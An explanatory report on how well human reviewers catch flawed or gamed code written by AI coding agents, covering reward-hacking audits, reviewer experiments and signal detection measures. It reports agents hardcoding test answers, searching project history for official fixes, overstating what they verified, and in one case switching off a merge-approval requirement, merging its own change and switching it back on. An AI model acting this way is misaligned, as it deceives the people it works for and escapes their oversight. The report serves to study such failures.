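# Human detection of flawed and gamed code written by AI agents

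## What a reviewer of AI-written code is asked to catch

In code review, someone other than the writer reads a change to a program before it goes into use. Software teams rely on it to find mistakes that automated tests miss and to make sure that more than one person knows how each part of a program works. For most of its history the writer was a colleague, but now it is often a coding agent, an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task.

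The main evidence on how much code AI writes comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure does not show how closely anyone read the code before merging it.

### One change, from instruction to approval

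Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a discount to an online shop. The agent has to write a function, `basket_total`, that adds up the prices in a basket and takes 10% off when the sum is 100 or more, and then make the checkout page use it. The project already contains two tests, which are short programs that run the function on a fixed input and compare the result with the right answer. In one test, the basket has items priced at 40 and 30, and the right answer is 70. In the other, it has a single item priced at 120, and the right answer is 108.

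The agent searches the codebase for the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again until both tests pass. It then submits its edits, usually as a pull request, which is a formal proposal to add them to the project. The reviewer opens the request and sees a diff, which marks the added and removed lines, along with a green tick beside the tests and the agent's summary. If the reviewer approves the request, the team can merge the change into the shared codebase.

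A sound version of the function takes five lines:

```
def basket_total(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total >= 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

Now suppose that the reviewer finds this in the diff instead:

```
+ TOTALS = {(40, 30): 70, (120,): 108}
+
+ def basket_total(prices):
+     return TOTALS.get(tuple(prices))
```

The summary reads: "Added `basket_total` with the 10% discount and connected it to the checkout. All tests pass." The tests do pass, but the function is just a table of two answers and does no arithmetic. Two items at 60 each should cost 108, but the function returns no total for them. It also fails on the first tested basket if the two items are in the opposite order.

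Programmers usually treat a passed test as evidence that the code also handles inputs the test leaves out. If a test expects a basket to total 108 after a discount, someone who has never seen that number is unlikely to produce it unless their discount rule is right, so passing is a reason to trust the rule on other baskets. That reasoning fails when the writer can open the test file and copy the answers. An agent working in a company's codebase usually can, so "all tests pass" doesn't by itself show that the code is correct.

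Agents have produced code similar to this table on real projects. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes two changes that passed their tests. One skips its work for the exact data path the test inspects. The other recognises the random numbers that the test generates and returns answers from a stored table. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, includes a generated program that scored 97% on the validation tests and 0% on tests held back from the agent.

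An honest session can look much the same to a reviewer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real transcripts by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes one in which a user pasted in a failing test report and asked for a fix. The agent made two edits, ran the 10 tests in question, then ran the wider suite, and reported that 256 tests passed and 8 had been left out. The tool output in the transcript matches those numbers, but someone who saw only the summary would have had to trust them.

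### Four kinds of flaw

Code can pass its tests and still be wrong in several ways, and reviewers need to read it differently to catch each one. All four changes below pass both basket tests.

| Flaw | What the agent wrote | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Honest bug | `if total > 100`, under a comment that reads "10% off sums of 100 or more" | Items at 60 and 40 cost 100 and should cost 90 |
| Misread requirement | 10% off each item priced at 100 or more | Two items at 60 cost 120 and should cost 108 |
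| Unfinished work described as finished | A correct function that the checkout page never calls, with a summary that the checkout now uses it | Customers with large baskets pay full price |
| Gamed code | The table of two totals | Every other basket gets no total |

A reviewer can find the unintentional bug from the diff alone, because the line of code doesn't match the comment above it. The reviewer still has to notice that one character is missing.

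The misread requirement is harder to catch. A shop could reasonably discount expensive items, and the code does this correctly, so the reviewer can see the error only by comparing the diff with the original instruction. Real instructions are also vaguer than this one, and they sometimes conflict with the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Rajan found 15 changes that followed the written task more closely than the project's own reference fix did. In such cases, the reviewer has to work out what the team wanted, and neither the tests nor the task description will settle it.

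A reviewer can detect unfinished work in a diff only by noticing what is missing. A careful reader of the basket change, for example, might notice that no line touches the checkout page. The diff doesn't show at all whether the agent ran or checked what it claims to have. In one Transluce transcript, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page required a login and the agent had not logged in. The code had no apparent fault, so a reviewer would have to read the session log or open the page to discover that the agent had not checked the link.

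Gamed code is easy to spot in the four-line basket example but much harder to spot in a change of several hundred lines. It can also look more legitimate. A function that subtracts a flat 12 from any sum over 100 also passes both tests, but it charges 188 for a basket that should cost 180. A reviewer cannot tell from the diff whether the agent fitted the 12 to the expected answer or misunderstood the instruction. The code is wrong either way, so the distinction hardly matters for the immediate decision, but it affects what the reviewer should suspect next. A misunderstanding tends to produce a consistent rule, which other inputs will expose, while code fitted to the tests may be wrong on any input the tests don't cover.

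### Why agents game tests

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. On coding tasks, the score usually depends on whether the tests pass. A table of the expected answers then scores as high as a working function, so training can make the model more likely to write such tables. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI raises its score in a way its designers did not intend.

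Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models search for leaked answers, using an environment built so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model searched anyway. The models looked through the project's history for the official repair, inspected the version-control system's internal storage, and searched the file system for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui's explanation is that models learned to do this in training environments where the answer did leak, which fits the behaviour but remains an inference from it.

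In a 2025 page on AI evaluations, NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the task explicitly prohibited it. This definition applies even when nobody can establish what the model understood. A code reviewer can use the same standard and ask only whether the change does what the team intended.

A model that takes the official fix from a project's history has cheated on a test of its ability, yet the code it submits may work perfectly. Gamed code in the basket table's sense does not work, so figures for cheating on evaluations only partly overlap with figures for wrong code. Most of the wrong code may not be deliberate, either. Manual inspection in *SpecBench* found that deliberate exploits were rare and that failures where features combine were far more common. On a task to build a database, agents often wrote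 separate code for each type of query. Each piece passed its own tests, but the assembled program failed on queries that mixed types.

### How often it happens

Rajan's audit comes closest to counting changes that pass their tests but are wrong. It drew on the 5,016 trajectories, or full records of an agent's attempts at tasks, that were used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model's developers had kept each trajectory because the agent's change passed the tests. Rajan took one change per task in 12 repositories, using only changes whose text differed from the reference fix, and ran both versions on new inputs. Of the 873 changes that gave a usable result, 530 behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input. For 169 of the 873 (19.4%), the difference appeared on an input that the task description covers.

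Rajan calls 19.4% an upper bound on the share of wrong code, since many of the differences are harmless ones of ordering or formatting. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873. With a second model's review included, 6.4% were wrong according to both models and 10.5% according to at least one. No person labelled any of the cases. The same procedure gave a rate of 5.4% for 485 changes in a second training set, and a stricter version gave 2.3% for 384 in a third.

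How much flawed code an audit finds depends heavily on what it counts as proof. *TestJack* (2026) is an auditing system in which AI agents write new tests from the task's instructions and trust a test only if the reference solution passes it. By Rajan's account, it rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs across five benchmarks, and 43.5% of those on the DeepSWE benchmark. Rajan's own check of DeepSWE confirmed 12 wrong changes out of 1,344, or 0.9%. It counted a change as wrong only if running the code showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model verdicts agreed. The two audits covered different models and runs, and Rajan presents the lower figure as a minimum, but the results are still too far apart to give a useful estimate for DeepSWE.

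Cheating looks worse on long tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR reviewed successful runs on software tasks from its Time Horizon 1.1 suite that would take a skilled person more than eight hours, and found that at least 16% of those runs were illegitimate. This figure excludes failed attempts, and some of the illegitimate runs may have produced working code.

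The estimate of a model's ability can change greatly depending on how a grader counts runs in which the model cheated. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of all tasks that take a person about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR considers neither number robust.

Transluce, the primary source on overselling, defines it as any message that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete, or better checked, than the transcript supports. Transluce found at least one instance in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions, and in 5.7% of 3,627 sessions by its own staff. Severe cases, such as an invented test result or a false report about deployed code, occurred in 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions, respectively.

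The gap between 34.7% and 1.8% comes largely from a demanding rubric. A claim counts even if it concerns a side issue, and even if it is corrected three messages later. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, did the judging, and staff spot-checked it. Most of the public sessions used a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. The sixfold difference between the public sessions and Transluce's own has no clear cause, because the users, tasks and models all differed. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports overselling by the agents he works with, but warns that the way he uses them probably makes it more common, because he gives them hard tasks whose results are difficult to check.

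None of these figures measures what share of the changes reviewed at a company are flawed (the prevalence) or what share of the flawed changes a reviewer would flag (the hit rate).

### Why a person still approves

Some of what a reviewer is asked to catch is procedural. Many projects use a setting that blocks any merge into the main copy of their code until a person has approved it and the tests have passed. An open pull request can do little damage while that setting is enforced, but agents sometimes get around it. Transluce found that agents weakened or bypassed some check on their work in 14.7% of 4,990 *SWE-chat* sessions, severely in 1.9%, although a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases. In one severe case, the agent switched off the approval requirement, merged its own change, which triggered an automatic deployment, and then switched the requirement back on.

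The other reason is that the available substitutes are weak. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed changes that an automated grader had passed, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, and would have rejected about half of those that passed. Maintainers can reject a change for reasons other than bugs, but a project needs its reviewer to decide whether to merge.

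A second AI model could read the code instead, and many teams already use one. Rajan's results give some reason for caution, even on a narrower task than approving code. An AI judge had to say whether a newly written test would catch a particular bad change, which anyone can check by running the test. Running the tests gave a clear result for 61 of the judge's "yes" answers, and 30 of those were wrong.

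## How experiments measure whether a reviewer catches flaws

In an experiment, researchers collect code changes they already know to be flawed or sound, give them to reviewers, and compare the verdicts with the known answers. This lets them count the flawed changes that reviewers approve. A company can count the changes its reviewers reject, but it doesn't know which of the approved ones are flawed.

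### The standard design

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical experiment of this kind, which tested whether reviewers miss more bugs in files that appear late in a change. The experiment did not involve AI.

Researchers first need code changes for participants to review. Fregnan and colleagues wrote a new Java change of five short files, so that no participant could have seen it before, and put a bug in two of the files. One bug is nearly the same as the honest bug in the basket function. Customers at membership level 2 should get a discount, but the code checks for levels above 2. The other is a missing `break` statement, which makes the program apply the default shipping rate on top of the UK rate.

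Some experiments use seeded flaws, which are bugs placed in the code on purpose. The experimenter knows where they are, but they may not resemble the mistakes that coding agents make. Others collect natural flaws from a project's history, which contains only the flaws that somebody eventually found. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark built from bugs in real pull requests, gives a human catch rate of 50%, but that number does not measure how good reviewers are because it follows from the way the benchmark's builders mixed bugs found before merging with bugs found afterwards.

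Next, the researchers have to establish which changes are flawed. The best proof is an input on which the code gives the wrong result. Where no single test settles the matter, they can use expert labels. For example, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) used labels from three engineers for records of gamed code in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Proving that a change is sound is harder, because it may fail on an input nobody tried. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), an experiment on AI reviewers, most false alarms were complaints about behaviour that the project's official fix also had. The scoring treats those complaints as mistakes, though some may have been fair.

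The researchers then assign reviewers to conditions at random, so that the better reviewers don't all end up in one group. In the file-order experiment, 56 people saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and 50 saw the reverse. Everyone got the same two bugs, so the experiment gives hit rates but no false-alarm rate. Measuring both requires including some sound changes. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) did this for AI auditors by preparing a clean and a seeded version of each program.

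The result also depends on what reviewers know and see. Fregnan and colleagues asked people to review as they normally would and did not mention the bugs, because someone who knows a bug is there will read differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the signs of a problem are available from whether the person notices them. If an agent falsely claims to have tested a page and the reviewer gets only the diff, a miss is weak evidence of how well the reviewer detects flaws.

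Finally, the experimenter records the verdict, the location of any problem the reviewer reports, the reason, the time taken and the reviewer's confidence. Time helps to show whether a higher hit rate came from longer reading. Confidence could help a team choose which approvals to check again, but only if reviewers are less confident when they are wrong, which isn't always the case. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models checked another system's restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. One model's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

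In the file-order experiment, 61% of reviewers found the discount bug when its file came first and 36% when it came last. For the missing `break`, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirty of the 106 reviewers found neither bug. The researchers excluded anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the task. This is sensible for testing file order, but it probably makes the detection rates higher than they would be in a workplace, where some reviewers approve code that quickly.

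### When a rejection counts as a hit

A rejection should count as detection only if the reviewer noticed the flaw. Suppose a reviewer rejects the basket function with the stored table of answers because `TOTALS` is a poor name for the table. The rejection is correct, but the agent will rename the table and resubmit, and the reviewer may well approve it. Similarly, a person who rejected half of all changes without opening them would reject about half of the flawed ones without noticing any flaws.

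Experimenters check a reviewer's reasons as well as the verdict. Fregnan and colleagues counted a bug as found only if a reviewer's remark was close to it in the code and clearly described it. One researcher classified the remarks and another checked the results. Chen and colleagues call a rejection a "right-reason hit" if it names the requirement that the code actually violated. In their experiment, 98.1% of the model reviewers' hits met this standard, so their near-perfect hit rate did not come from rejecting everything.

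A reviewer can also identify a flaw and still accept the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, the model Claude Haiku 5.5, on its high-effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches but identified the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the missing behaviour as outside the task's requirements. A human reviewer could likewise point out a flaw and then approve the change. An experimenter who scored only comments would count this as a success, even though the flawed code would still go into use.

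### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and threshold

Alongside the hit rate, H, experimenters need the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly flags.

Suppose 10 of 200 changes are flawed, and a reviewer has a hit rate (H) of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.1. The reviewer catches 6 flawed changes, misses 4, and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 sound ones. Accuracy is then 88.5% (177 correct verdicts out of 200), lower than the 95% someone would score by approving every change without reading it.

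Accuracy produces this absurd ranking because it gives equal weight to missed flaws and false alarms. The reviewer prevented six flawed merges but raised 19 needless objections. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, that is worthwhile if a missed flaw is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely for most software.

H and F still each depend on both how well the reviewer can tell flawed code from sound code and how suspicious they have to be before they object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint tone in noise, separates the two. It assumes that each change leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion, and that these levels follow one bell curve for sound changes and another, centered at a higher level, for flawed changes. The reviewer rejects any change whose suspicion level is above a threshold.

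```
sensitivity   d′ = z(H) − z(F)
criterion     c  = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2
```

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is 0 for a reviewer who can't tell flawed code from sound code. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to reject code and negative when they reject it readily. In the example, z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5.

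The first three reviewers below have the same sensitivity and differ only in their threshold. Each reads the same 200 changes.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flaws caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects readily (c about −0.1) | 80% | 24% | 8 | 46 | 76% |
| The example above (c about 0.5) | 60% | 10% | 6 | 19 | 88.5% |
| Rejects reluctantly (c about 1.0) | 40% | 4% | 4 | 7 | 93.5% |
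| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 95% |

Accuracy rises down the table as the reviewers catch less. A company that rewarded accuracy would be training its reviewers to approve.

Chen and colleagues found such a shift in their AI checkers. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how the system had supposedly verified it, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The checkers were no worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66), but c moved from −0.94 to −1.59 and false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. The experiment included no people, and the evidence against each planted error was always on screen, so it can't show what a persuasive account does when the error is hidden. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises the same concern about human decisions made with AI help. Studies of these decisions usually report accuracy and how often people agree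 with the AI, and neither measure shows whether the design of the AI tool has moved people's threshold.

If a poor hit rate comes from low sensitivity, reviewers need better information, more time or more skill. If it comes from too high a threshold for reporting flaws, reviewers may already notice the problems and need a reason to report them.

The formulas can mislead when few changes are flawed. When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite, so researchers commonly replace 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of changes of that kind. For the person who approves all 200 changes unread, this makes H 0.05 and F about 0.003, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. The d′ is above 0 only because there are 190 sound changes and 10 flawed ones, not because the reviewer has any skill.

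Requiring reviewers to give the right reason for a rejection lowers the hit rate (H) but not the false-alarm rate (F), since a sound change has no flaw to name. A reviewer who rejects 10% of all changes at random has a d′ of 0 when only the verdict counts, but a negative d′ when a hit also requires the right reason. Studies should therefore report the hit rate with and without this requirement. They should also report H and F separately, because summary scores can mislead. The 63% "detection rate" that Deshpande and colleagues give for the best AI model in their tests is an F1 score, which combines misses with false alarms, and not the share of gamed code that the model caught.

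### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When they cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

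When targets are rare, the main change seems to be in people's threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more reluctant to report a rare target, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was larger when the experimenter told people after every image whether they had been right, probably because repeatedly hearing "correct, nothing there" teaches them to expect nothing. The average may be too high, since smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

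According to a leading account, people miss rare targets because two separate thresholds shift, so they demand more evidence before calling something a target and stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

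Flawed code may be about as rare as the targets in these experiments. In most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and Rajan's estimates of wrong fixes among changes that passed their tests ranged from about 1% to 7%. A diff also resembles a medical scan in that it stays on the screen until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts medical scans with older vigilance experiments, in which the signal appeared briefly and vanished.

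But the combined studies used letters, shapes, objects, luggage and medical images, and reading code is different. Someone looking for a T among Ls knows what a T looks like, but a code reviewer has to work out what the code does and compare it with what the team wanted, and the flaw may be a missing line. Some misses therefore happen because the reviewer didn't understand the change, and there is no obvious reason why those should depend much on how rare flaws are.

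A lack of feedback could even reverse the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As examples of a category became rare, people counted more borderline cases as belonging to it. Code reviewers seldom get quick feedback, since a bug may surface months later or never, so a reviewer who rarely sees a serious flaw might start objecting to trivial ones. In applied search tasks, which are closer to real work, withholding feedback removed the usual shift but did not reverse it.

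The size of the effect can't be carried over to code, and its direction is only a reasonable guess. Experimenters still have good reason to distrust a hit rate measured with half the changes flawed, because the same people might catch a smaller share of the flaws when only 5% of changes have them. Telling participants that flaws are rare may not fix this. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, expectations that people form from experience affect their search differently from expectations they get from instructions. AI reviewers are not a safe stand-in for human ones, because the models that Deshpande and colleagues tested got better at naming the type of hack when harmless records made up more of the batch.

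### The cost of realism

An experiment with realistic prevalence needs an enormous amount of reading. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new review procedure raises the hit rate from 60% to 75%. They accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. If all the judgements are independent, the number of flawed changes needed in each arm, meaning each group under comparison, is

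```
n = [1.96·√(2·p(1−p)) + 0.84·√(p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2))]² / (p2−p1)²
```

where p1 is 0.60, p2 is 0.75 and p is their average, 0.675. The answer is about 150. If half of the changes are flawed, reviewers in each arm have to read about 300. At 5% prevalence they have to read about 3,000, which at ten minutes per change comes to some 500 hours per arm.

Experiments with small samples give imprecise estimates of how often a reviewer catches flaws. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, the AI audits found 10 of 12 seeded defects (83%). The 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 95%, so the result is compatible with a true hit rate of 60% or 75%.

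The figure of 150 is also too low for most real designs, because judgements by the same person are not independent. Some reviewers catch far more flaws than others, so ten verdicts from one person carry less information about reviewers in general than one verdict from each of ten people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flawed changes each reviewer sees and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. With ten flawed changes per reviewer and a modest ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each arm needs about 29 reviewers instead of 15. If 5% of changes are flawed, each reviewer has to read 200 changes to see ten flawed ones.

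Having every reviewer work under both conditions removes much of this penalty, because each person is compared with themselves. This works less well for testing the effect of training, because someone who has learned to predict failures can't unlearn the habit before reviewing under the ordinary procedure.

Verdicts cluster by flaw as well, since some bugs are easy for everyone to catch. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgements from only 19 tasks, and they calculated their uncertainty at the task level. The file-order experiment had 106 reviewers but only two bugs. It is good evidence that file order matters for that discount bug, but much weaker evidence about bugs in general.

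If researchers make half of the code changes flawed, reviewers can read far fewer changes than they would if flaws were as rare as they are in practice. The experiment can still compare two review procedures fairly if rarity affects both equally, but reviewers may catch a different share of flaws in a workplace.

### Measures that stand in for detection

Because detection takes so much effort to measure, many studies measure something easier, most often whether people understand the code. But a person can fully understand a change and still approve a flawed one. For example, the basket function written from a misread requirement gives 10% off each item priced at 100 or more. A reviewer who is asked what it returns for two items at 60 can correctly answer 120 without noticing that the shop wanted 108. Reviewers also sometimes spot a missing check without understanding the rest of the change.

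A quiz can also be too easy to show whether help makes a difference. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave 20 students short Java programs to read, some with an AI assistant's help, and then four multiple-choice questions on each. The average score was 3.22 out of 4 with the AI and 3.23 without it. Students got full marks on about half of the programs, which left little room for the quiz to show a benefit from the AI. A reaction-time test did show a difference, as students took 11.2% longer to respond to a small vibrating motor when they had the AI, a sign that they were working harder.

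Writing an explanation requires more of a reviewer than answering a multiple-choice question, but the reviewer can do it by rewording the agent's summary. Roughly a quarter of the students in that experiment relied on the AI's explanations instead of reading the code. Predictions of what a change will do are harder to copy from the summary, and an experimenter can score them by running the program. Still, a reviewer may predict every output correctly without realising that one of them is not what the program should produce, and the chosen inputs may not trigger the flaw.

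Review comments are plentiful and easy to collect, but they don't reliably show whether a reviewer caught a flaw. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files shown later received fewer comments, which fits what happened to the discount bug. But only about 12% of those pull requests had any review comment from a person, and a lack of comments can mean that a reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing, or that nobody read it. A reviewer can also write useful comments and still miss most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, 78.0% of one commercial tool's comments were useful, yet it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Sorting comments automatically can also miss real detections. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) used keywords to identify reviews that had caught a security flaw, and acknowledges that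 this method would miss any comment phrased in other words.

Counting the defects that appear after merging comes closest to measuring what a company cares about. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bugs back to the changes that introduced them and compares agents' changes with people's. But a low count can mean that the reviewers were good or that the code was already good, and the count leaves out flaws that reviewers caught and flaws that nobody reports. For example, the version of the basket function that subtracts a flat 12 from any sum over 100 undercharges a basket of 101 by 1.90, which few customers would report.

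## Experiments in which people review flawed or gamed code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions, some of which passed every check but were still wrong. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). This experiment is the closest to everyday work with an agent. In the others, people did narrower tasks. For example, students judged contest programs and contractors wrote critiques.

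### Supervising an agent whose code passes the checks

Each participant did six tasks. For each one, they read a list of requirements, asked the agent for a function, and ran a fixed set of checks that the code had to pass before they could hand it in. They could also edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They moved on when they were satisfied. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

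The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the checks fail, and participants readily noticed that something was wrong. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement or appeared only on unusual inputs. In a billing task, for example, the function had to subtract refunds from a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored them. Rerunning the example from the task description might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

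Participants did at least some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks. The table shows how far each attempt got.

| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
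| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific risk. Participants misread a revealing result much less often, so the main difficulty was knowing what to test. The hit rate also depends on what counts as a hit, and is at most 45% if recognising the defect is enough. Dissanayake and colleagues scored success only on tasks with a seeded defect, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare it with.

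Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first three tasks. After seeing how those solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the next three. One participant, who had expected to pass all of the first three tasks but failed one, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

The 28% is probably the better guide to a reviewer who has no special reason for suspicion, but it is imprecise. With one result from each of 36 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 44%. Success also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, so a different choice of defects could have changed the average substantially. Half of the functions that initially passed the checks were wrong, a far higher share than Rajan's audit suggests for real changes.

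A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. If the pattern holds up, the extra care would usually wear off too soon to help in ordinary review, where a long run of correct changes usually separates an obvious failure from the next subtle one.

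Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Rechecking only the approvals that reviewers felt unsure about would therefore have missed most of the failures. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. These ratings were mainly useful when compared with the same person's other ratings, since some people call all their work thorough.

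Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Anyone who found a defect also had to fix it and test the new version, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped participants catch the defects they missed. The share of silent defects fixed rose with self-described programming skill, from 17% for the six beginners to 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

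### Programs trained to pass simple tests

The defects seeded in that experiment were chosen in advance, but a model in training can learn which mistakes its evaluators miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward a model for answers that people approve of. The reward usually comes from an automatic stand-in for human approval, since asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

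Wen and colleagues based their stand-in for human approval of programs on how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The model therefore trained against a very weak test suite rather than directly on human approval, and such weak tests also encourage gamed code.

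The evaluators were 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They judged programs that the model had written before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The problems came from APPS, a benchmark of difficult algorithm puzzles. Its full set of tests, about 34 per problem, determined whether a program was correct. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They earned the most for correct, fully confident verdicts.

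On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the programs written before the training and 47.9% of those written after it. In the previous section's terms, their hit rate fell from about 70% to 52%. Wen and colleagues call the approvals of wrong programs "false positives", but for a reviewer they are misses. The overall error rate, which counts both misses and false alarms, rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

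Nine of the ten students got worse, and reduced effort doesn't explain it. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Their explanations suggest why the later programs were harder to reject. Wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test a student wrote, while later ones could pass all three to five of the student's tests. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Students who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, which the trained model was better at passing. In one example, the later program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, against 58.3% for the earlier program.

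The main criticism of this experiment concerns the model's training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a reanalysis by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, found that the training code cut off long inputs, so the model did not see the whole prompt in roughly a third of the programming problems. The training code also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, or word fragments, which may have led it to write dense code that is hard to read.

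The critics retrained a model only on the experiment's other task, answering questions about long stories. The original setup had cut the stories so short that most questions were unanswerable. When the critics used the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy to over 70% and the gaming disappeared. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human evaluations. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original researchers reply that cutting off inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies may have the same problem.

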